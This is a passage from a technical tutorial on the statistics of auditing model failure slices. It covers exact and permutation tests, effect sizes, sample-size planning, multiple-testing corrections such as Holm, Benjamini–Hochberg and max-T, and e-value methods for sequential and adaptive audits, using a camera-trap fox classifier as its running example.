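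In one example, the model was right on 230 of 300 credit records, but on only 14 of 21 records with a particular credit history. The p-value was 0.193, and it would have been below 0.05 only with 12 or fewer correct answers. Ackerman and colleagues are right that the same accuracy is stronger evidence in a larger slice, but they appear to be mistaken that doubling the slice would make the result significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. That figure is the probability of 27 or fewer correct answers. The p-value should also include the probability of exactly 28 of 42, which raises it to 0.076.

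FreaAI applies this test to the same data in which it found the slices. On the 300 credit records, it fitted decision trees to the model's errors and obtained 639 candidate slices, 185 of which had a p-value below 0.05. Low p-values were to be expected, because the trees were fitted to find places where errors were common. Ackerman and colleagues left the correction for multiple tests to later work and call the p-value an "initial sanity check". A slice of 21 credit records with a true accuracy of 60% would fail this check about half the time, so their view that slices which fail are not worth investigating is too strong for small slices.

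### Photos that are not independent

Both the z-test and the exact test assume that errors on different photos are independent. Suppose instead that the photos came in bursts of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between errors within a burst. By the same formula used for near copies from one prompt, the effective number of photos is the actual number divided by 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The z-score falls from 2.5 to 1.6, and the p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.057.

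The group can also keep every photo, instead of one random photo per visit, and run a permutation test that shuffles the snow labels between whole visits. If some cameras are harder for the classifier than others, the labels should be shuffled only among visits to the same camera. Otherwise, a badly placed camera in a snowy valley could make snow appear to cause errors.

The number of visits limits how strong the evidence can be. With three snowy visits and three others, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below 0.05 no matter how many photos the cameras took. Visits during the same snowstorm may also resemble each other. If they do, the group should shuffle whole days or weeks.

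### What to compare the slice with

The fox group compares snow photos with the rest. Chung and colleagues do the same in Slice Finder, while Ghosh and colleagues compare a slice with the error rate of its whole class, including the slice itself. Including the slice in the baseline shrinks the difference:

difference from all photos = (1 − share of photos in the slice) × difference from the rest

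If 5% of photos show snow and their error rate is 9 points above that of the rest, it is 8.6 points above the overall rate. For night photos, which make up 60% of the archive, the same 9-point difference shrinks to 3.6 points. A fixed cut-off against the overall error rate will therefore miss failures that affect most of the data. An ordinary two-sample z-test comparing a group with the whole archive would also be wrong because the group's photos are in both samples.

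*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which concerns medical images, compares examples that have an attribute with examples of the same class that lack it. For the fox group, this is the earlier comparison restricted to fox photos, which leaves fewer photos to test. If 40 of the 100 snow photos show a fox, the test can use only those 40 snow photos.

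The group should choose the baseline based on the decision it has to make. It must choose before the test, because trying all three baselines and reporting the largest difference would be another form of selection.

### No difference, or no more than a margin

With enough photos, even a difference of half a point would produce a small p-value against the null hypothesis of no difference. If the group builds its 5-point margin into the null hypothesis instead, it subtracts the margin before dividing by the standard error, which is 4.2 points when each group keeps its own error rate:

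z = (9 − 5) / 4.2 = 0.95

The p-value is about 0.17, so the group can't claim that the difference exceeds 5 points.

Requiring the measured difference to pass a minimum is a weaker check. If the true difference is exactly 10 points, the measured difference will reach 10 about half the time, no matter how many photos the group collects. Repantis and colleagues say that their 10-point minimum is not a significance test and does not guarantee a true difference of that size. Zhang and colleagues object to fixed error-rate thresholds because error rates vary so much between patterns, and they use a trend test instead.

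Slice Finder combines a test of no difference with a minimum effect size. It works with the model's loss on each example. If μ is the average loss, σ the standard deviation of the losses and n the number of examples, with S for the slice and R for the rest, Welch's t-test uses

t = (μ_S − μ_R) / √(σ_S² / n_S + σ_R² / n_R)

This test suits groups of different sizes and with different amounts of variation. The effect size is

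φ = √2 × (μ_S − μ_R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

An effect size of 1 means the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. Unlike t, the effect size doesn't grow simply because there are more examples. Chung and colleagues cite a rule of thumb in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large and 1.3 very large.

For the snow photos, the loss can be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Then t is 2.1, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.017, and the effect size φ is 0.26. Chung and colleagues used a minimum effect size of 0.4 in their experiments, so the snow hypothesis would fall short. Against a 10% baseline, an effect size of 0.4 requires an error rate of about 25%. A conservation group that would act on a 5-point difference should set its minimum in percentage points instead.

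Slice Finder runs its significance test only on slices that have already passed the effect-size minimum on the same data. This selects slices whose losses happen to be high in that data, so its p-values are smaller than they should be. Applying both checks to a confirmation set avoids this.

### How many photos the test needs

The group should calculate the sample size before it starts collecting. If p₁ is the error rate it wants to detect on snow, p₂ the rate in the comparison set and p̄ their average, the number of photos needed in each of two equal groups is

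n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided threshold of 0.05 and 2.807 for 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20 hypotheses. For 80% power, z_β is 0.842. With p₁ = 20% and p₂ = 10%, the required sample size is 157 photos per group at the 0.05 threshold and 338 at 0.0025.

| Error rate on snow, against 10% elsewhere | Photos per group, threshold 0.05 | Photos per group, threshold 0.0025 |
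|---|---|---|
| 15% | 540 | 1,164 |
| 20% | 157 | 338 |
| 30% | 49 | 105 |

Detecting a 5-point difference takes more than three times as many photos as detecting a 10-point difference. The exact test needs somewhat more photos than the formula gives, about 20 more per group for a 10-point difference. If the photos come in bursts like those described above, the required numbers are 2.5 times as large.

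Photos without snow are plentiful, so the two groups don't have to be the same size. Having 100 snow photos and 400 others is about as informative as having 160 of each. Each additional comparison photo helps less, and even an unlimited number would be no more informative than 200 of each.

With these 500 photos, the z-test has about 83% power to detect an error rate of 20% on snow at the 0.05 threshold, but only about 48% at 0.0025. To reach 80% power at the stricter threshold, the group would need about 190 snow photos and 760 others. It has to fix these numbers in advance, because stopping as soon as the p-value is small enough would produce more false discoveries unless the test accounts for early stopping.

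## Correcting for a fixed list of hypotheses

The exact test gave the snow hypothesis a p-value of 0.013. That is below 0.05, which would be a reasonable threshold if snow were the only condition tested. But snow was one of 20 conditions on the conservation group's shortlist, and about one in 20 harmless conditions passes that threshold by chance. The threshold the group should use depends on how many hypotheses it tested and which kind of mistake it wants to limit.

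### Which hypotheses count

The group has to correct for every hypothesis it tested on the confirmation photos, including those it later dropped as uninteresting. For example, Repantis and colleagues' benchmark result for texts dense in names had a p-value of 0.008 before correction and 0.28 after correction for all 34 properties tested. If they had counted only the 20 properties with a difference of at least 10 points, the corrected value would have been 0.17, and if they had counted only the one property worth writing about, it would have stayed at 0.008.

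Researchers need not correct for hypotheses they dropped while screening on the discovery set. They can also drop a condition because too few confirmation photos meet it. Repantis and colleagues excluded one property because it held for 141 of 150 questions, which left only nine without it for comparison. But testing snow against three different baselines counts as three tests.

*What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* (2026), a paper from another field, corrects for all 141 hypotheses tested, not just the 18 headline findings. Of these hypotheses, 84 passed a correction that limits the false discovery rate (FDR) to 5%, and 67 passed one that limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. Three of the headline findings passed only the FDR correction. Some hypotheses were refinements of earlier ones, so the list grew during testing. The rules below do not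 allow for this, because they assume that the group fixed its list before it saw any confirmation result.

### Bonferroni and Holm

To keep the family-wise error rate at 5% for 20 hypotheses, the Bonferroni rule requires a p-value of at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 for a test to pass. If all 20 null hypotheses are true, each test has at most a 0.25% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. The rule works under any dependence between the tests, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

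Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that the later thresholds can be less strict:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19, the next with 0.05 / 18, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and report the hypotheses before it.

Suppose 16 of the 20 null hypotheses are true. By the same addition, there is at most a 5% chance that any of those 16 has a p-value of 0.05 / 16 or less. Otherwise, Holm's rule makes no false discovery. If it reaches a true null hypothesis on the sorted list, it has passed at most the four real failures, so the threshold is no higher than 0.05 / 16 and the rule stops. This argument also needs no assumption about dependence.

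Every result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm's rule, and sometimes others are too, so Holm recommends his rule wherever people use Bonferroni. In his example of ten tests, four have no effect, four have a very large effect and two have a moderate one. The chance of finding both moderate effects is 44% with Bonferroni and 57% with Holm's rule. The gain is small when few null hypotheses are clearly false.

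Holm's rule does not produce narrower confidence intervals than Bonferroni's. If the group wants 20 intervals that are all correct with 95% probability, it can calculate each at the 99.75% level. The interval for snow then runs from about −4 to 22 points, compared with 1 to 17 points when snow is considered alone.

### Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure limits the FDR instead. With m hypotheses and an FDR limit of q, it works as follows:

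1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × q / m.
3. Report that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

The table gives the first eight p-values in the fox audit, and the other twelve are all above 0.12. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.0025.

| Rank | Condition | p-value | Holm, 0.05 | BH, 0.10 | BY, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
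| 1 | Animal half hidden by grass | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | Night | 0.0021 | 0.0026 | 0.010 | 0.0028 |
| 3 | Rain on the lens | 0.0063 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 0.0042 |
| 4 | Snow | 0.013 | 0.0029 | 0.020 | 0.0056 |
| 5 | Fog | 0.021 | 0.0031 | 0.025 | 0.0069 |
| 6 | Distant animal | 0.034 | 0.0033 | 0.030 | 0.0083 |
| 7 | Several animals | 0.048 | 0.0036 | 0.035 | 0.0097 |
| 8 | Branch in front of the lens | 0.09 | 0.0038 | 0.040 | 0.0111 |

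Without correction, the group would report seven hypotheses at 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm report two, and BH at 10% reports five, including snow.

BH relies on an estimate of the share of reports that are false at a given cut-off. If the group reports every p-value up to 0.021, chance alone should produce at most 20 × 0.021 = 0.42 reports on average. The group has five reports, so it can estimate that 0.42 / 5, or about 8%, are false. With a cut-off of 0.034, the estimate is 0.68 / 6, or about 11%, which exceeds the limit.

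BH reports a hypothesis that misses its own threshold if one with a larger p-value passes. If the p-value for snow were 0.0205, it would exceed its threshold of 0.020, but BH would still report snow because fog passes at rank 5. Holm's rule instead stops at the first miss.

The calculation also shows why the correction must include the 13 hypotheses with p-values above 0.05. BH at 10% on the other seven alone would compare the largest p-value, 0.048, with 0.10 and report all seven. It would likewise report every hypothesis on any list from which someone had already removed the p-values above 0.05.

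The 10% limit applies to the average share of false reports over many audits. A single audit can exceed it, since one false report out of five is already 20%. Even if the classifier has none of the 20 faults, BH at 10% will report at least one in up to 10% of audits.

*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) compares the two approaches on a clinical trial in patients whose breast cancer had spread to their bones. Six of the trial's 18 outcomes had p-values below 0.05, and its published summary reported all six as significant without correction. At the 0.05 level, Bonferroni keeps two of the six and BH keeps four.

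Earlier work had shown that, for independent tests, BH holds the FDR to q times the share of null hypotheses that are true, or 8% if 16 of the 20 are true and q is 10%. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended this result to tests with a form of positive dependence. Roughly, if one harmless condition happens to show a higher error rate, high error rates in the other conditions must not become less likely. Their proof also covers tests based on whole-number counts, such as the exact test.

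For any other dependence, the Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) procedure divides q by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m and then applies BH. With 20 hypotheses the sum is 3.6, so a limit of 10% becomes 2.8%, and BY reports only two of the fox group's hypotheses.

Newer methods recover some of the lost power. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu et al., 2025) describes a version of BY that never reports fewer hypotheses than the original and still works under any dependence. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) does the same for BH, under the same positive dependence that BH requires. When some p-values are much smaller than BH needs, Goeman's method relaxes the requirement for the larger ones. At a limit of 10%, it made 15 discoveries on a data set with 34 hypotheses, compared with 12 for BH. On a data set with 15 hypotheses, both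 methods made 9. Goeman's method helps most when many null hypotheses are false, which will be rare in an audit of a good classifier.

### What overlapping conditions do to these guarantees

Because snow, winter and white backgrounds occur together, the same misread photo can count as evidence for all three.

The dependence between two tests can be calculated from the slices. Let s_A and s_B be the shares of photos in slices A and B, and s_AB the share in both. If errors are unrelated to either condition, the correlation between the two error-rate differences is

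correlation = (s_AB − s_A × s_B) / √(s_A(1 − s_A) × s_B(1 − s_B))

Suppose 5% of photos show snow, 25% date from winter, and all the snow photos are winter photos. The correlation between snow and winter is then 0.40. If 6% of photos have a white background and 4% have both a white background and snow, the correlation between the two is 0.71. But conditions that exclude each other have negatively correlated results. If summer also covers 25% of photos, its correlation with snow is −0.13, and the correlation between day and night is −1.

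Bonferroni and Holm hold the family-wise error rate to 5% in all these cases, but they lose power when conditions overlap. In the extreme case, 20 wordings select exactly the same photos, so the group is running one test, and Bonferroni limits its chance of a false discovery to 0.25% instead of the 5% it would accept.

BH's proof covers positive overlap, but not a list that includes opposites such as snow and summer. The proof for BY implies that with 20 tests and q = 10%, BH's actual FDR could be as high as 36% under the worst possible dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution behind such a worst case "quite bizarre" and cite research showing that for two negatively correlated normal tests, the false discovery risk is only slightly above the limit. Goeman adds that positive dependence is sufficient but not necessary for BH, which appears to work in many situations without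 it. BH is therefore a reasonable choice for most audits. A group that needs a proof that covers its list can use BY, or remove one of each pair of opposites.

### How duplicates make room for a false discovery

Even when BH's guarantee holds, duplicates can make a report misleading. Suppose snow causes a serious failure, and the list of 20 contains it in five wordings, all with tiny p-values. The other 15 conditions are harmless. BH compares the smallest p-value among those 15 with the rank 6 threshold of 0.030. If snow appeared only once, the list would have 16 hypotheses, and BH would compare the same p-value with the stricter rank 2 threshold of 0.0125.

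If the 15 harmless conditions are independent, the chance that the report includes at least one of them is about 37% with five wordings and about 18% with one. The FDR stays within the limit in both cases. It is lower with five wordings (7.5%, compared with 9.4%) because the five correct entries make any false ones a smaller share of the report. But if the report includes one harmless condition, a reader who recognises the five wordings as one failure sees two findings, snow and the harmless condition, and half of them are wrong. Counted this way, the average false share with five wordings is about 20%, twice the limit.

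Removing the duplicates after running BH doesn't help, because it removes four correct reports and leaves the false one. Repantis and colleagues warn more generally that filtering a list with a controlled FDR doesn't automatically preserve that control. The same problem arises if the group runs BH and then reports only the surprising findings, because false discoveries may well be more surprising than real ones.

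Merging overlapping conditions before the test avoids this. Nested conditions also need a rule. Slice Finder, the system of Chung and colleagues, drops a narrow slice if a broader one already qualifies, so it would not report both "snow" and "snow at night". It does allow slices that partly overlap, such as people in Germany and people with a bachelor's degree.

If the group can't agree on which wording to keep, it can test them as a group first. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* treats several tests as versions of one loosely defined hypothesis. For "snow", "winter" and "white background", the method works like this:

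1. Calculate the three p-values and take the smallest.
2. Shuffle the record of which photos the classifier got wrong, recalculate the three p-values, and again take the smallest. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. The p-value for the group of conditions is the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value is at least as small as the real one.

The conservation group can then apply Holm or BH to one p-value per group of conditions. The FDR will refer to groups of conditions, which is closer to how readers count failures. But confirming a group of conditions shows only that at least one of its wordings describes a real difference. The minP paper argues that naming the wrong wording is not fundamentally misleading if a closely related one is true. This argument is less reassuring in an audit, because the remedy for snow on the ground may differ from the remedy for thick winter coats. To tell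 these two conditions apart, the conservation group would need photos of snow in autumn and of winter days without snow.

### Shuffling the errors and keeping the slices fixed

Shuffling can also replace Bonferroni for the whole list. The group needs one set of confirmation photos in which the matcher has marked all 20 conditions, rather than a separate sample for each condition. The group keeps the marks fixed and shuffles the errors across the photos. This breaks any link between errors and conditions, but "snow" and "white background" still apply to mostly the same photos, so their differences rise and fall together as they would in real data.

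The max-T rule uses the largest difference from each shuffle. If T_j is the real difference for condition j, M_b the largest of the 20 differences in shuffle b, and B the number of shuffles, the corrected p-value is

p_j = (1 + number of shuffles with M_b ≥ T_j) / (B + 1)

The group reports every condition with a corrected p-value of at most 0.05. If none of the conditions matters, the group will report one or more of them in at most 5% of audits.

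With 20 unrelated conditions of similar size, max-T is about as strict as Bonferroni. If the list instead had five unrelated conditions, each worded in four nearly identical ways, max-T would require an ordinary p-value of about 0.010, while Bonferroni would still require 0.0025. Duplicates therefore reduce power much less under max-T than under Bonferroni.

Max-T has two weaknesses. The first is that it may have only weak control. Dudoit, Shaffer and Boldrick (2003), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Microarray Experiments*, call control weak if it holds only when all null hypotheses are true, and strong if it holds for any mixture of true and false ones. They consider weak control unsatisfactory because it is unrealistic to expect all null hypotheses to be true. Holm's rule has strong control. Max-T shuffles all the errors, which imitates a classifier with no faults, and Repantis and colleagues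 note that it has strong control only under further conditions, which they do not claim for every audit.

The other weakness arises if the group compares raw differences. With an error rate of 10%, the difference for a slice of 20 photos varies by chance about twice as much as the difference for a slice of 100. Small slices will then produce most of the largest values and raise the threshold for every other condition. Dividing each difference by its standard error, or using p-values, avoids this. As with a single test, the group should shuffle whole visits if the cameras take photos in bursts.

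### Random subsets in SubROC

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) uses random subsets to test each condition and then corrects the list with BY. It searches tables for subgroups defined by column values, such as married women, in which a classifier does unusually badly. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

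It searches one part of the data for subgroups and tests them on another. For each subgroup, it draws 1,000 random subsets of the test part, each with the same number of records and the same mix of classes as the subgroup. The p-value is the share of these subsets on which the classifier does at least as badly as on the subgroup. Matching the class mix matters because a different mix can change the measured performance even when the classifier is no worse at telling the classes apart. For the fox group, this would mean comparing the 100 snow photos with random sets of 100 photos with the same number of foxes.

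On a data set of about 49,000 census records, a basic search for low AUC returned five subgroups that averaged 27 records each. Their AUC was on average 0.92 below the overall value, but none passed the test. Siegl and colleagues then changed the search to favour larger and more balanced subgroups, and counted a narrow subgroup's poor performance only to the extent that it was worse than that of the broader subgroups containing it. Of the 100 subgroups this search returned, 77 passed. The top five averaged about 6,500 records, with an AUC only 0.06 below the overall value. On the smallest data set they list, which has 690 records, this search returned 41 subgroups, and none passed.

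The 77 subgroups overlap, so they represent fewer than 77 separate weaknesses. For pairs of subgroups in the top five, an average of 61% of the records in at least one subgroup were in both. BY's guarantee holds despite this overlap, but each version of a weakness still counts as a separate discovery in the FDR.

A thousand random subsets are also too few for a list this long. With 100 subgroups and a limit of 5%, BY compares the smallest p-value with about 0.0001. A subgroup can pass this threshold in SubROC only because SubROC records a p-value of zero when none of the 1,000 subsets does as badly. A subgroup with a true p-value of 0.001 has a 37% chance of getting a zero. The max-T formula avoids zeros by adding 1 to both counts, but then 1,000 draws can't produce a p-value below about 0.001. The fox group should use at least 100,000 shuffles, or the exact test.

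### Decoys in JANUS

JANUS, the procedure of Repantis and colleagues, estimates the number of chance findings directly, without calculating p-values. Starting from a list of L slices, it works in four steps:

1. Pick one of the slices at random and shuffle its yes-or-no labels across the discovery examples, leaving the errors where they are. The result is a decoy, a slice of the same size that has no connection with the errors. Repeat this to make K decoys.
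2. Calculate the error-rate difference for every real slice and every decoy, ignoring the sign.
3. For a threshold τ, count the real slices R(τ) and the decoys D(τ) whose differences are at least τ. The estimated false share is

   (L / K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

4. Choose the smallest threshold for which this estimate is at most 10%, and pass the selected slices on to the held-out examples.

A slice counts as confirmed if the difference on the held-out examples has the same sign and is at least 10 points.

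Suppose the fox group made 200 decoys for its 20 conditions. If five real conditions and four decoys showed a difference of at least 9 points, the estimated false share would be (20 / 200) × 4 / 5 = 8%, and the 9-point threshold would be acceptable. If six conditions and eight decoys passed at a threshold of 8 points, the estimate would be 13%, which is too high. This calculation is nearly the same as BH's, except that the share of decoys that pass (4 in 200, or 2%, at 9 points) replaces the p-value cut-off.

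Repantis and colleagues state that JANUS does not guarantee control of the FDR, partly because a small number of decoys can miss differences that arise by chance. If 1% of shuffled slices would pass a threshold, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 decoys will pass it, and the estimated false share will then be zero. In their simulations without real patterns, JANUS made false reports more often than BH. JANUS also applies one threshold to slices of all sizes, although a 9-point difference is weaker evidence in a slice of 20 examples than in one of 100.

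They compared JANUS with standard rules in three audits of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. One was the controlled test with linked tables, in which they had deliberately made some questions harder. The other two used samples from the public benchmarks MuSiQue and LongBench v2, where nobody knows which patterns are real. All the rules used the same slices, data split and check on held-out examples. The table shows how many slices each rule selected.

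| Rule | Controlled audit, 10 slices | MuSiQue, 7 slices | LongBench v2, 41 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test at 0.05, uncorrected | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| BH at 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| BH at 0.10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-T at 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average count over shuffles, 0.10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| JANUS, 0.10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The "average count" rule uses the same formula as JANUS, but replaces the decoys with the number of slices that pass when the errors are shuffled, averaged over 499,999 shuffles. It selected the same six slices as JANUS and BH at 10%, and every slice selected by any rule passed the held-out check. Repantis and colleagues conclude that the decoys showed no advantage over the permutation methods. For a fixed list of yes-or-no conditions, an auditor can get exact p-values with little computation and apply BH to them, so there is little reason to rely on a few hundred decoys.

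BH at 10% selected more slices than the uncorrected test at 5%. For ten hypotheses, its threshold at rank 6 is 0.06, so two of the six slices must have had p-values between 0.05 and 0.06. A corrected test can be less strict than an uncorrected one if its limit is higher, so an audit report should state both the rule and its limit.

Max-T selected one more slice than BH at 5%, even though controlling the family-wise error rate is usually stricter than controlling the false discovery rate. The extra slice combined three difficulties and covered only 20 of the 160 questions. Repantis and colleagues applied max-T to raw differences, which makes a small slice with a large difference more likely to be selected than its p-value would suggest.

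### Choosing what to control

Controlling the family-wise error rate lets the group defend each finding separately. As *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* explains, if the chance of any false discovery is at most 5%, the chance of one from a particular test is also at most 5%. An FDR limit applies only to the list as a whole. Fog is on the BH list partly because four other conditions had smaller p-values, and someone who quotes the fog result alone can't apply the 10% limit to it.

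Holm's rule therefore suits findings that could each lead to a decision with serious consequences, such as withdrawing the classifier from night use. It also suits short lists, where it loses little power. BH is more suitable when the findings will serve as leads for further work.

The chance of a false discovery also grows with the number of audits. If the group audits ten harmless classifiers with Holm at 5%, there is a 40% chance of at least one false discovery. By contrast, Benjamini and Yekutieli point out that if each of several lists has an FDR of at most 10%, the combined list does too, provided the lists are large and don't consist entirely of true null hypotheses.

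The fox group plans to collect more photos for each condition it reports, so it chooses BH at 10% before running the tests. It reports all five conditions and notes that half-hidden animals and night would also have passed Holm's rule at 5%.

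## Testing while examples are still arriving

Snow photos reach the conservation group one at a time over the winter, and someone has to label each one. It would be convenient to test the snow hypothesis after every photo and stop as soon as the result is clear, but the tests described so far don't allow this because they assume the group fixed the number of photos beforehand.

### Why repeated checks break a p-value

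Suppose the classifier's true error rate on snow is exactly 10%, so the null hypothesis is true. A single test after 100 photos, with a threshold of 0.05, would wrongly confirm the snow hypothesis 4% of the time. If the group instead tests after every photo and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false discovery is about 9% within 20 photos and 17% within 100. The chance is higher because an unlucky run of errors at any point can push the p-value below the threshold, and the group then stops before later correct answers can raise it again.

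The chance of a false positive keeps growing with more photos. For most common tests, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a tester who keeps collecting data long enough will eventually get a p-value below 0.05 even though the null hypothesis is true. The final report may not reveal this, since it would show only an ordinary sample size and p-value. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, call this problem the "look-elsewhen" effect, because a chance excess can appear at different times as well as in different places.

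The group could plan 100 checks and apply the Bonferroni rule to them, but each check would then need a p-value of at most 0.0005. The group would also have no valid way to continue testing after photo 100.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. An e-process is a running e-value whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever the tester chooses to stop.

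*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea as a betting game. The group starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the classifier will misread the next photo. The odds are set so that the bet makes no profit on average if the null hypothesis is true. The group may change its bets as it learns more and stop at any time, but it can't borrow. If it multiplies its money by 20, either it was very lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

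By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the group stopped on reaching 20 and had more than a 5% chance of getting there, it would end with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average. That is more than the 1 it started with, which is impossible in a fair game. The bound covers every check the group will ever make, so the group doesn't need to decide in advance how many to make.

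### A likelihood ratio for the snow slice

The group can build an e-process by comparing two claims about the classifier's accuracy on snow. The null hypothesis is that it is at least 90%, and the group bets that it is 70%. For each photo, the evidence is multiplied by the probability of the result at 70% accuracy, divided by its probability at 90%:

- an error multiplies the evidence by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3
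- a correct answer multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9 = 7/9

At a true accuracy of 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. At a higher accuracy, the average multiplier is below 1. The e-process is therefore valid for the whole null hypothesis.

After 20 photos with six errors, the evidence is

3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴ ≈ 21.6

This is above the threshold of 20, so the group can confirm the hypothesis. Five errors would give only about 5.6, although an ordinary test planned for exactly 20 photos would give a p-value of 0.043, below the usual cutoff of 0.05. The group needs stronger evidence than in the ordinary test, but it can keep adding photos if the result is inconclusive, and it may finish sooner. For example, if the classifier misread the first three photos, the evidence would already be 27, and the group could stop.

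The group can also decide when to give up by using Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which uses the same running ratio but also stops when the ratio falls below a lower limit. With a limit of 0.05, twelve correct answers in a row would end the snow test. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* compares how many flips different tests need to tell whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. A test with a fixed sample needs 280 flips to keep both kinds of error at 5%. In simulations, Wald's test needed about 138 flips on average for the fair coin and 139 for the biased one. It needed about 235 when the true share of heads was 55%, halfway between the two.

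The e-value depends heavily on the size of the bet. In the earlier test on 100 photos, the classifier made 18 errors and the p-value was 0.010. Betting on 70% accuracy would have given an e-value of about 0.4 for the same photos, which is no evidence. The 70% bet loses money in the long run whenever the true error rate is below about 18.6%. A bet on 80% accuracy, which doubles the evidence for each error and multiplies it by 8/9 for each correct answer, would have given 16.8. The group can't choose between the bets after seeing the results, but it can split its starting money equally between them, which would have given the average of the two e-values, about 8.6.

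Even a well-chosen bet tends to produce fewer false discoveries than the limit allows, which reduces its power somewhat. In the snow test, only an error can push the evidence past 20, and each error triples it, so it lands between 20 and 60. If it landed at 30 on average, the chance of a false discovery would be at most 1/30, or 3.3%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which studies how to check whether a service runs the language model it advertises, found a larger gap in simulations. With a limit of 5%, an e-process wrongly flagged 0.45% of honest services, compared with 2.35% for Wald's test. A tester who fixes a maximum number of examples can use a threshold below 1/α, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows. However, a tester who continues past that maximum may lose the guarantee.

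An e-process also needs independent photos. After one error in a burst of photos, the group could profit from betting on another even if snow made no difference, so it should still keep one random photo per visit.

### When to multiply and when to average

Suppose the first winter's 20 snow photos contain five errors and give an e-value of 5.6. The result is promising, so the group collects 20 more the next winter, and those also contain five errors. The product is 5.6 × 5.6, or about 31, so the group can confirm the hypothesis, even though the first result prompted the second test. Multiplying e-values is valid if each has an expected value of at most 1 given everything the tester already knew, and new independent photos meet this condition.

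Counting the first 20 photos twice would also give 31, but without any new evidence. Similarly, if two matchers select overlapping sets of snow photos and the group multiplies the e-values from each set, it counts the shared photos twice. The group should average the e-values instead. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) notes that the average of several e-values is an e-value however they depend on each other. If the two e-values are 30 and 4, their average is 17, which is below the threshold of 20.

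Averaging e-values is a poor choice when multiplying them is valid. *E-values* (2019) simulated many independent observations that each carried a little evidence. The product of the e-values grew large, but their average had very little power.

### Audits that move from group to group

The snow test examines a single slice. In many audits, someone instead labels between 10 and 50 examples, chooses each one based on earlier results, and switches to another condition when the current one looks harmless. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what such an audit can establish. They designed the framework mainly for generative models, but it needs only a score for each output, so it also applies to classifiers.

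The user chooses a target accuracy q and a minimum group size ε, for instance 90% and 5% of all photos. The framework then tests two null hypotheses:

- **The model's null** is that every group containing at least a share ε of the inputs has an average accuracy of at least q. Rejecting it means that the model has a failure somewhere.
- **The auditor's null** is that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a budget of m examples and will choose only failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

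Before getting each label, the auditor picks a group and draws a random example from it. If the model's null is true, the error rate is at most 10% in whichever group the auditor picks, so the bets from the snow example remain valid even if the auditor changes groups after every photo.

Because of this freedom, a rejection shows that some sizeable group falls below the target, but not which one. Suppose the auditor finds three errors in eight snow photos and two in six night photos. The evidence is 7.7 from the snow photos alone and 3.3 from the night photos alone. Neither is near 20, but their product is 25, so the auditor can reject the model's null. To confirm that snow falls below the target, the auditor needs a separate e-process that uses only snow photos, and a correction if other conditions are tested as well.

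### What it takes to pass

The two null hypotheses can't both be true, because an auditor can't find a failing group if none exists. Zhou and colleagues use this to show that the tester can run both tests at level α without a Bonferroni correction.

But both null hypotheses can be false, because a model may have a serious failure that the auditor never finds. The paper's main theorem gives a condition that rules this out in the limit. A strategy is asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failing group exists, the groups it selects eventually have an accuracy below q. For such a strategy, as the budget m grows without limit, exactly one of the two null hypotheses is true, and passing the audit means that no sizeable group fails. Sampling at random and fitting a good enough model of the errors can satisfy the condition. So can some methods that balance trying new groups against returning to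 the worst ones. Every real audit has a finite budget, however, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular finite budget.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test can have more than an α probability of rejecting the auditor's null before example m, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find a failure on the next attempt. After example m, the tester bets in the other direction. With a target of 90% and a bet on 97% accuracy, each correct answer multiplies the evidence by about 1.08, so the evidence takes 40 photos to reach 20 even if every answer is correct.

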